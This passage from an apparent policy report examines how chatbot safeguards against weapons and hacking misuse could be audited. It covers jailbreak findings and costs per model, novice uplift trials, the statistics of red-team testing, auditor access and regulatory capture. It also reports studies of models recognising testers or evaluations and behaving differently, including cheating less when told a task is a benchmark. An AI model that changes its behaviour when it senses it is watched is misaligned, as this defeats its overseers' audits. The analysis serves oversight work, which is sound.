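The reporters also used a standard jailbreak to get ChatGPT to discuss a lethal virus that Esvelt had used in a demonstration at the White House in 2023. OpenAI had had almost three years to address that subject. Publicity had not led to a fix, just as it had not for the old Reddit jailbreak in *Dark LLMs*.

The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven outside experts. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called some of the strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists, who may find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make the virus. Gustavo Palacios of Mount Sinai in New York doubted that an amateur could assemble a virus, which he compared to a Swiss watch, but he too worried about experienced people.

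Clymer and colleagues plan for a novice in their example. If Kuhn and Palacios are right, a safeguard standard that does the same would leave out the people who gain most from a chatbot's help with viruses.

The transcripts cannot show how often chatbots fail, because readers see the dozen or so conversations that went wrong and none of the refusals. The experts chose which conversations to hand over, and some of these experts, especially Esvelt, have warned about biological risks for years.

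### Improvement at some companies

Safeguards were worse two years earlier. In May 2024 the British institute tested five publicly available models and found all of them "highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks" (Villegas, 2024, *AI chatbots ‘highly vulnerable’ to dangerous prompts, UK Government finds*). Some models gave harmful answers even when the testers did not try to get around the safeguards. The questions covered far more than weapons, and one asked for an article denying the Holocaust. The models already had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology but struggled with hacking exercises meant for university students.

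By late 2025 the institute's experts needed more than seven hours to break the better of two systems. FAR.AI's tests in July 2026 suggest the leading systems have since moved further ahead. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using its tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. For Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates $58 for a jailbreak that worked in every subject, or $24 for hacking alone.

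These prices assume an attacker who makes little effort. On some models, an experienced red-teamer found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Any serious criminal group could afford $14,000, which is less than half the budget Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical novice.

Still, supporters of self-regulation can cite the $14,000 figure as proof that companies improve without a law, while opponents can cite the $58 figure in response. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found has a known defence, so xAI didn't need a scientific breakthrough to do better. The voluntary system has solved part of the problem at the companies that tried hardest, but attackers can use another company's chatbot instead.

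### Hours instead of weeks

None of these tests shows that a chatbot caused harm, or would have. GAO concedes that the information in its four attack plans was not new, but says the platforms assembled it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months".

The speed of a chatbot's help could matter a lot, because many people give up early. Someone who would have lost interest after a month of reading might finish the planning in an evening.

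But GAO's summary doesn't describe a second team doing the same planning with a search engine, so "weeks or months" is an untested estimate. It also covers only planning, and a chatbot does not shorten the time needed to obtain materials or practise.

GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, similarly cites analysts who say that chatbots help people combine publicly available information, check whether a plan is feasible and put the steps in order. This reduces uncertainty mostly for people who already know something about the subject.

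### Trials with novices

Researchers can measure uplift by giving the same tasks to two groups, one with chatbots and one with only the internet. Earlier trials often had only eight to ten participants. Two larger trials published in February 2026 seem at first to contradict each other.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Ten participants had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without chatbots. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program, and the researchers randomly assigned each to one condition. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems. Novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

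Experts without AI had attempted four of the eight sets, and novices with chatbots beat them on three, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. More tellingly, the chatbots alone often did better than the novices using them. People were evidently not getting the best out of the models, and could gain more with practice.

About 90% of participants also reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. This is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because it rests on the participants' own impressions and because a well-designed safeguard should let many dual-use questions through.

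The other trial took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. The researchers gave 77 of them internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups received training only in safety and, beforehand, in how to use a language model.

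The tasks imitated the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

Too few people finished for the comparison to show much about whether chatbots help. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

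The group with chatbots did slightly better on other measures from the same trial. It had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. More of its members also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that chatbots made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean chatbots made success less likely, to 2.62.

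Participants who had chatbots rated them less helpful at the end than in the second week, and both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource. The chatbots often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and chemicals, and novices were unlikely to notice the errors.

The two trials are more compatible than their headlines suggest, because a chatbot can explain a procedure very well and still leave someone unable to carry it out. Zhang and colleagues measured whether people could find the right answer, and Hong and colleagues measured whether they could do the work.

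By Northmere's figures, novices would succeed 0.013 times a year without any chatbot and 0.200 times with an unprotected one, or about 15 times as often. If the chatbot instead multiplied their successes by only 1.42, the unrounded estimate from the laboratory trial, they would succeed about 0.018 times a year. Northmere would then meet its limit of 0.05 extra attacks without any safeguards.

But a real project has many steps, and small advantages can multiply. If the chatbot gave the same advantage separately at each of five steps, the combined effect would be:

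1.42⁵ ≈ 5.8

Attackers would then succeed about 0.075 times a year, including 0.062 added by the chatbot, and Northmere would fail. The same trial results could therefore lead to a pass or a fail, depending on how the steps combine.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think people overrate the need for hands-on skill. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They argue that language models can put into words much of what makes such projects succeed. The example is a good warning against assuming that amateurs will fail, but it is weaker evidence about chatbots, since he built the bomb without one and bomb chemistry may be easier to learn from text than virology.

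Both trials are also dated, since they used models from mid-2025, among them OpenAI's o3. That June, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some of o3's successors to reach its high-risk level, at which a model could help people with little scientific training make biological weapons unless the company added protections. The laboratory participants had access to GPT-5, which OpenAI did rate "High", only for about the last two weeks. Anthropic says its later model, Fable 5, could give a malicious user significant uplift. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. Their trial is decent evidence that chatbots had not turned novices into virologists by summer 2025, but weak evidence about whether they can now.

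The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, helped fund the laboratory trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over its design. The team registered its main measure in advance and kept the assessors from knowing who had used a chatbot, which would have made it hard for a funder to bias the result.

### People who meant harm

Attackers have used chatbots. In January 2025, Las Vegas police said that a soldier who had blown up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel had asked ChatGPT about explosives beforehand. The FBI said that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, that May had also used an AI chat program to research explosives. Police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor whom they accused of trying to extract ricin, a poison, for an Islamic State attack. A lead investigator told the New York Times that the doctor had sought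 advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches.

These cases show that people planning violence use chatbots, but they do not show that the chatbots made a difference. The soldier belonged to the US Army's special forces and the Gujarat suspect was a physician, so neither was a novice like those in the trials. OpenAI said that, according to public reports, the physician had sought information already available online. GNET places toxins such as ricin between improvised chemicals and complex biological weapons, so the difficulty that novices had with viruses in the laboratory may not apply to ricin.

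The evidence that chatbots give attackers practical help is stronger for hacking, where the model can do some of the work itself. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Claude carried out most of the operation, and people stepped in only occasionally. The attackers didn't have to culture cells or buy chemicals, so they had much less to do to turn a good answer into a successful attack.

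Counting biological attacks will not show for a long time whether chatbots are making them more common. Only a few dozen have occurred since 1970, fewer than one a year, and most were small. Even if chatbots doubled that rate, it could take a decade to be sure.

Attempts to get dangerous information are more common than attacks, and chatbot companies can see them. Hundreds of people have asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons since summer 2025, and some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow, according to reporting relayed by The Decoder. Biology and terrorism experts who examined some of the conversations considered the information dangerously accurate. This is the most direct evidence that the failures found by testers also happen with real customers. It doesn't show what those customers intended, since some may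 have been novelists or bored teenagers.

OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report any of these incidents to the authorities, and was not legally required to. It has since become more willing to report users to the police. On 30 October 2026, the company said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, a figure that Bot Mutiny describes as OpenAI's own claim. It is unclear how many involved weapons.

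### The companies' reply

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI said the transcripts the New York Times showed them did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google added that the information was public and that its newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" questions.

The reply about detail has some support. Alexandra Sanderford, who works on safety at Anthropic, said there is "an enormous difference" between plausible text and what a person would need to act. The laboratory trial found such a difference, but it covered only novices and viruses, whereas Kuhn thought the advice could help skilled biologists and Palacios worried about experienced people. Neither trial covered bombs or attacks on the grid, so the companies cannot use either to dismiss GAO's results.

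Pointing out that information is public is a poor defence when a chatbot has picked out the few correct pages from thousands and explained them. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people without chatbots could search the whole internet but were about a quarter as accurate as those with them. Much of what they needed was public, but they couldn't find it or didn't understand it when they did. The defence is adequate when a chatbot only repeats what is on the first page of search results.

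Google may well be right about its newer models, though the same article mentions a recent report that Google's latest model was worse than its leading competitors at refusing high-risk biology questions. It is also a little odd that Google stopped giving the old answers if they really were harmless. Google most likely stopped out of caution, which would be to its credit, but this suggests that the company was less sure than its spokesperson that the answers were harmless.

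OpenAI rated GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because the model could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding worrying answers after the release, yet the company lowered the rating that autumn, according to The Decoder's summary. OpenAI may have had good evidence for the change. Hundreds of conversations with real users would be a better basis for such a decision than any trial with students, but only OpenAI has all of them.

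## Whether a test can show that safeguards hold

An auditor could use OpenAI's records of real conversations to learn how the company's safeguards have failed so far. To certify a chatbot, the auditor would also have to assess whether its safeguards would withstand attacks nobody has tried yet, and opponents of compulsory audits doubt that anyone can do this.

A tester can easily prove that safeguards fail, since one working jailbreak is enough and the company can run it again to confirm the result. When a tester finds no jailbreak, there may be none, or the tester may have missed one, and an auditor can't determine which from the test.

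### What 3,000 failed attempts prove

Suppose an auditor tries 3,000 times to get a dangerous answer and fails every time. Suppose also that every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the others. The probability of 3,000 failures in a row is (1 − p)^3000. The auditor then finds the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

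(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

If about 3,000 attempts to get past the safeguards all fail, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 0.1%. If the rate were any higher, the auditor would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes. When every attempt fails, dividing three by the number of attempts gives the approximate upper limit.

A rate of one in 1,000 sounds reassuring, but an attacker can try more than once. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is:

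1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.63

Even if 3,000 attempts to get past the safeguards all fail, the auditor can't rule out that an attacker with 1,000 tries would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker could make that many tries in a month by sending 33 messages a day. The true success rate per try might be much lower, or even zero, but the auditor would need far more attempts to show that it is lower.

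| Attempts, all failed | Success rate the auditor can't rule out | Chance that an attacker with 1,000 tries succeeds at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

Software can send 300,000 messages fairly cheaply. Grading 300,000 answers correctly is harder.

### Attackers learn and share

These calculations are valid only if the attempts are independent, which they rarely are. An auditor might take 30 techniques and try each with 100 different wordings. If the wordings of each technique all succeed or fail together, the auditor has effectively run 30 tests instead of 3,000. The shortcut then gives a limit of about 10%, a hundred times higher. The UK AI Security Institute warned in November 2026 that the choice of attacks can make tests of monitoring systems misleading.

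Real attackers can also learn from a refusal, change the request and try again, so their later attempts have a better chance than their first. Even repeating the same request can help, because a model may answer it differently each time. In the British institute's 2024 tests, four models gave harmful responses in 90% to 100% of cases when researchers repeated the same attack patterns five times, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*.

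Attackers also share what works. If 1,000 strangers each try once at a success rate of 0.1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If that person posts the jailbreak online, the other 999 can improve their odds by copying it, as people could with the old Reddit jailbreak described in *Dark LLMs*.

The lack of independence between attempts sometimes helps the company. An unimaginative attacker may repeat an idea that won't work 1,000 times, and a company that bans accounts can stop people long before the thousandth try. The 63% figure is therefore a poor forecast for any particular attacker. It is more useful as a warning that 3,000 failures prove little, even under assumptions that make the auditor's job easy.

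### Measuring effort instead

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. To count, the jailbreak has to get answers about as accurate as those from a similarly capable model without safeguards. The institute has broken every system it has tested, so the time taken is more informative than a pass or a fail.

The table lists the times that the institute or its staff have published, along with press and company accounts of its later tests. The figures in the third and fourth rows come from *State of Jailbreaks* by Davies (2025), who works at the institute.

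| System | Subject | Expert effort |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading systems, 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Later of the two, released six months afterwards | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
| A model discussed in December 2025 | Biological misuse | 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful content | 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Hacking | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, before its launch | Hacking | Hours, for some of the jailbreaks |

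The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied for the test, including tasks with many steps. The security vendor Penligent relays OpenAI's account that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of GPT-5.6 testing before launch. OpenAI reproduced those attacks and took measures against them, but the institute expected further red-teaming to uncover similar ones.

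These figures are good evidence that biology safeguards improved between 2024 and 2025, but much weaker evidence of progress since then, because the 2026 figures concern hacking. The published times for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 show no obvious improvement in hacking safeguards. A jailbreak that takes an expert one working day is also not much of an obstacle to a government's hackers.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker with ten tries would still get through at least once about 59% of the time. An auditor also can't use a score on a fixed set of attacks to determine how long an expert would need to find one outside the set.

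More capable models do not necessarily have better safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' general ability with their resistance to attack and found that ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Its testers also found that, even within one subject, models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. According to Davies, open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

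A single search is also a rough measurement because its length depends partly on luck. If every hour of searching has the same chance of success, finding a jailbreak after seven hours is consistent with an average search time of anywhere from two hours to more than 200. The difference between five, six and seven hours is therefore not evidence that one system is harder to break than another. The gap between 10 minutes and seven hours is stronger evidence, because if the two systems were equally hard to break, luck would produce a gap that large only about once in 20 comparisons.

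An auditor can apply the same reasoning to a search that fails. If a team spends 60 hours and finds nothing, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that similar teams would need more than about 20 hours on average to succeed. The auditor gets this figure by dividing the hours by three, which reverses the shortcut from the first calculation. Anthropic's 1,700 hours of red-teaming without a fully successful attack would imply an average of more than about 570 hours. But that treats all the red-teamers as equally skilled, and the best of them might need much less time.

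An auditor can certify that finding a jailbreak takes at least a certain amount of effort, although nobody can certify that none exists. A standard could require, for example, that a team with stated skills and access try for 60 hours to find a jailbreak and fail. The result would also fit into the risk calculation of Clymer and colleagues, which treats safeguards as a delay for attackers.

The effort needed to find a jailbreak can be measured in money instead of hours, especially when software does the searching. Timm and colleagues first divide what they spent on a model in one subject by the number of jailbreaks they found. They point out that this average can mislead when many of the jailbreaks are minor variants of one another. Suppose a search costs $1,000 and finds 100 jailbreaks, or $10 each. If all 100 are versions of one trick, an attacker may have to spend far more than $10 to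 find it. They therefore also estimate what an attacker would spend to find one jailbreak.

Automation makes effort harder to measure. In February 2026 the British institute introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems, so tests measured in hours of human work may increasingly understate what an attacker with computers can do. Companies can also automate the search for jailbreaks. According to *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to look for universal jailbreaks in its GPT-5.6 models. The institute still found jailbreaks in every round before launch, so even a very large search by one method doesn't replace testing by a different team with different ideas.

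Measuring expert effort also gives little direct information about amateurs. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than an expert to develop a similar attack, but a novice who can copy a published one may need only minutes. An auditor should therefore report how long the team took to find a new jailbreak and, separately, whether any public jailbreak already works.

### Results go out of date

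The effort needed to get past a chatbot's safeguards can change overnight if the company alters its filters or the underlying model. In pre-release testing of GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026 and reported its first findings, including the weakened refusals, four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and the model went on sale on 17 November. A certificate based on the October version would already have been wrong about the model's refusals by the time it went on sale.

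In that case, the tester had time to check the repair. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the British institute found its six-hour jailbreak, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying that the final version worked. The updates may have fixed the weakness completely, but the institute could confirm only that an earlier version had failed.

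The usual remedy is repeated testing. OpenAI says it is continuing to test GPT-5.6 now that the model is in use, partly with automated tools. An outside auditor could similarly have software replay every known jailbreak whenever the company changes a filter or a model. This would catch old weaknesses that return, as can happen when retraining weakens a model's refusals. Finding new weaknesses would still require searches by experts, which cost too much to repeat after every small change but could take place at fixed intervals and before each major release.

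Putting a date on the audit report would help too. If Northmere changed its filters in May, customers could then see that a report from April no longer described the product they were using.

### When the model recognises the tester

A model may also treat an auditor differently from an ordinary customer. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, a study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues of what happens when a model recognises its user. They gave two Claude models the same tasks under 280 identities, changing only the user's details. The identities fell into four groups of 70: famous people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the American public as the baseline.

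The average effects of being a famous AI person were small:

| Measure | Famous AI people compared with the general public |
|---|---|
| Claude's confidence that it would act as it said | 1.4 percentage points lower |
| Claude's estimated chance of solving a hard problem | 1.5 percentage points lower |
| Marks out of 10 that Claude gave another answer | 0.11 lower |
| How often Claude reasoned before answering a borderline request | 10 percentage points higher |
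| Outright refusals of borderline requests | About the same |

Some individuals' names had much larger effects. Claude was suspicious of borderline requests 7.3 percentage points less often when they were sent under the name of Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, and it gave substantive help 8.1 points more often. With the name of Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising language models, Claude was suspicious 14 points more often and gave substantive help 13 points less often. Each name was used for only about 100 requests, so chance alone would typically move the suspicion figure by nearly three points, which makes the shift for Bender more reliable than the smaller one for Askell.

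This error could skew an audit in either direction. An auditor whom the model treated like Bender would report stronger safeguards than the public experiences, while one whom it treated like Askell would report weaker ones. Auditors couldn't apply a standard correction, because the effects differ between models. When Zhong and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, Askell ranked 45th for overall effect, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky ranked first, and there were no significant differences in suspicion between individuals.

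Reading a model's written reasoning would not reliably reveal that it is responding to the user's identity. Zhong and colleagues compared 24 models from six families, using Askell's name because it had a large effect on Claude. When the user was identified as Askell, 22 of the models reported lower confidence in their own behaviour, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. Some older models, such as GLM-4.6 (64% of cases) and Claude Opus 4.5 (30%), often mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in fewer than 3% of cases, though their behaviour still changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, mentioning the user's identity in 63% of cases.

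The study is only modest evidence that audits of dangerous answers are inaccurate. Its requests were borderline, none of the answers seemed truly harmful, and the rate of outright refusal hardly changed. A model that helps a famous researcher a little more with an ambiguous question might still refuse everyone who asks about nerve agents.

Models can also notice that they are being tested and change their behavior. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when they are being evaluated. The UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for models reasoning about deliberately doing badly. It found none, although in a few cases models noticed the test and acted differently.

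In an OpenAI study of AI agents, all six models did worse in tests than in comparable real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how the models reacted to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Its results improved when it was told what the test was for and got worse when it was told the wrong purpose.

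A small experiment on a newer model suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, forum user peralice (2026) reports adding one line saying that a task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating on the task fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Both studies concern how agents carry out tasks, so neither shows what happens when somebody asks how to make a weapon. But they give auditors reason to check test results rather than assume that they are accurate or err in a known direction.

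Companies sometimes treat users differently on purpose, as OpenAI does with accounts it considers higher risk. A red-teamer who sends hundreds of dangerous requests from one account could easily end up in that category, and would then be testing stricter safeguards than a new customer would face.

The proposed remedy for these problems is to test the public product covertly, as GAO did with four chatbots. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, doubts that sampling random conversations would be enough, because it doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems. He says the field doesn't really know how to solve the wider problem.

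Steinhardt's objection is stronger against passively sampling customers' conversations than against covert testing, since a covert tester can choose what to ask. An auditor could put the same questions to the chatbot from a known testing account and from several ordinary ones. A large difference in the answers would mean that the known account's results don't apply to the public. The ordinary accounts would need believable names and conversations, because a model may recognise a blunt question about nerve agents as a test whoever asks it.

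### Who decides that an answer is dangerous

Every failure rate depends on somebody's judgement of the answers. For example, biologists and AI companies disagreed about the New York Times' transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk, because the answer may be inaccurate or too hard for a novice to use.

Even careful graders can disagree about which answers count as dangerous, and that can decide whether a company passes. Suppose Northmere's auditor collects 200 answers under a standard that allows up to 5% to be dangerous. A grader who counts every answer that complies with a harmful request finds 12, or 6%, and fails the chatbot. A grader who counts only answers that are accurate and usable by a novice finds three, or 1.5%, and passes it.

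Software graders also make errors, and FAR.AI's missed about a quarter of the successful jailbreaks in a sample. That figure doesn't cover Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The software's miss rate for those models can't be calculated, because people who checked the answers for Timm and colleagues found no successful jailbreaks. But an auditor most needs to know the miss rate when a model appears to have resisted every attack.

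If the software also missed a quarter of the successes in the auditor's 3,000 attempts, the auditor could rule out only success rates above about 0.13%, instead of 0.1%. An attacker with 1,000 tries would then have up to a 73% chance of success. The software also wrongly flagged two of 100 harmless answers from GPT-5.5. At that rate, 3,000 harmless answers would produce about 60 false alarms for an expert to read.

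Using a language model as the grader also brings back the problem that results can depend on who is asking. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude gave lower marks to people it recognised, and that telling it to be more objective narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Three of four detailed sets of grading rules closed the gap, but the longest did not, so adding more rules isn't a dependable solution.

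Shared grading rules would still help if they specified whether an answer must be accurate to count as dangerous, how much detail it must contain and which kind of attacker it must help. MLCommons' benchmark already scores many models on one scale, but auditors would also need to apply the rules in the same way. Before an audit, each auditor could grade the same set of answers, already scored by experts, and publish how often their grades matched the experts' scores.

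An auditor could measure how often graders miss dangerous answers by secretly planting some among the answers they grade, using a version of the model without safeguards to produce them. If the graders caught 45 out of 50, the auditor would know that they miss roughly one in ten, even if the protected chatbot never gave a dangerous answer. Both the common set and the planted answers would contain real instructions for causing harm, so a government body with secure premises, such as the UK AI Security Institute or CAISI, would be the natural place to keep them.

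## What access auditors need and what keeps them independent

An auditor who wants to plant dangerous answers among those graders check needs a version of the chatbot without safeguards, which only the company can supply. Much of the other evidence in an audit comes from inside the company too. With this access, the auditor may leak the company's secrets, or may become too friendly with the company, or too dependent on it, to report bad news.

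### What each kind of access shows

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) use three levels of access to a model in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send questions and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings and the ability to retrain it. White-box access adds the weights, the training data and detailed internal documents.

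These levels mostly describe how much of the model an evaluator sees. Filters, account bans and repair logs are outside the model, so someone auditing safeguards needs access to them too.

An auditor can start with an ordinary account on the public product. This is enough to test whether the safeguards as a whole stop a dangerous question, but not to tell which safeguard stopped it.

A version with the filters off lets the auditor measure each layer separately. Suppose Northmere's app answers 2 of 1,000 dangerous requests, 400 with the filters off, and 950 with the refusal training removed as well. Training therefore stops 550 of the 950 requests the model could answer, and the filters stop 398 of the remaining 400. If the filters failed, the app would answer 200 times as many dangerous requests, but an auditor who had tested only the app would not know this.

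An auditor with access to the filters could read the rules they enforce, run test questions through them at several settings, and check that every product's traffic passes through them. Those tests could give an outsider the two error rates missing from Anthropic's account of its biology filter.

Red-teaming and incident records show what the company knew and when. They are much more useful if staff wrote them at the time, since a repair log compiled the week before the audit proves little. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) similarly argues about the FRONTIER Act that oversight begins too late without records from the time.

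Interviews help an auditor make sense of those records. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, argues that auditors mainly need access to people. He told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. An engineer might mention that colleagues loosen a filter whenever it slows the service down, which nobody would write in a policy. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds that employees may tell visiting evaluators about concerns they have not raised with management.

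Hurel and colleagues rate the security risks of each kind of access and suggest remedies for each risk. The table applies their work to the access an auditor of safeguards would need. They do not cover interviews, so the last row draws on Charnock and colleagues.

| Access | Main security risk | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | The evaluator finds a jailbreak and it spreads (high) | A time limit on testing and an agreed procedure for disclosing jailbreaks |
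| Version with safeguards off | Someone steals the evaluator's login and gets a chatbot that will answer anything (high) | Physical security keys, logins that expire automatically, and a check of the evaluator's own security beforehand |
| Filters and settings | Someone uses the details to write questions that get past them (medium) | Access only to what the test requires, in a system that prevents copying |
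| Red-teaming and incident records | Working jailbreaks or dangerous answers leak by accident (high) | Secure storage, staff training and a duty to report any leak |
| Staff interviews | The evaluator learns trade secrets and later joins a competitor (not rated) | Confidentiality agreements and a waiting period before taking such a job |

Access given to outsiders can be stolen or misused. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access on the day its limited release began. The contractor's access may have had nothing to do with auditing, but an auditor's login could be misused in the same way.

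An auditor can usually test for dangerous answers without access to the model's weights, which is the riskiest kind of access. In 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted it online. If Northmere's staff run the unprotected version of their model on Northmere's own computers, the auditor can test it without holding a copy.

The ratings are the judgement of experts, including some from the AI companies, and Google supported the project. Many of the examples behind the ratings do not involve evaluators, so these examples are better evidence of what could go wrong than of how often it does. Still, most of the remedies are ordinary computer security measures, so a company could reasonably insist on them but would have trouble arguing that security risks make an audit impossible.

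### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess whether models behave as intended, including during training. His main aim was to make a slowdown in AI development verifiable.

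Under his proposal, the evaluators would get access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish their findings, Krywko reports. Anthropic could redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

Chiodo calls Amodei's view of the task "extremely naive". He expects that evaluators who get a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks will make friends with the staff and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", meaning the evaluators would come to share the company's outlook.

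Amodei's precedent, the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, partly supports the critics. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review how it supervised banks. His 2009 report described supervisors who deferred to the banks. One person told him that within three weeks on the job, they had seen regulatory capture set in.

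Chiodo's advice also creates a difficulty, since the auditors who talk to staff most are the most likely to befriend them. One solution is to have some auditors interview Northmere's engineers and collect the records, while colleagues who have never visited the building decide what the evidence shows. A third group could test the public app covertly.

Both critics worry about the right to redact. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves that right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety", and Edwards expects commercial and political interests to determine what gets removed.

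Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from the nonprofit METR had started work with employee-like access. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). On 5 November METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

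The redactions did not stop METR from disagreeing in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR was also free to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. But the critics were right that a lot would be redacted, so readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence they cannot see.

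Redactions are easier to justify in an audit of dangerous answers, since nobody should publish working jailbreaks. But a company could call almost anything "proprietary", including how often its filter misses a question about nerve agents. The audit contract could prevent this by listing figures that the company may never redact, such as the filters' error rates and the time staff took to fix each jailbreak.

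### A more detailed design

Charnock and colleagues described how such an arrangement might work. The company would have to give evaluators whatever they asked for, unless it gave them a specific reason for refusing. The evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company would see each report before publication and could redact sensitive material within narrow limits, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affected the conclusions. A named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government.

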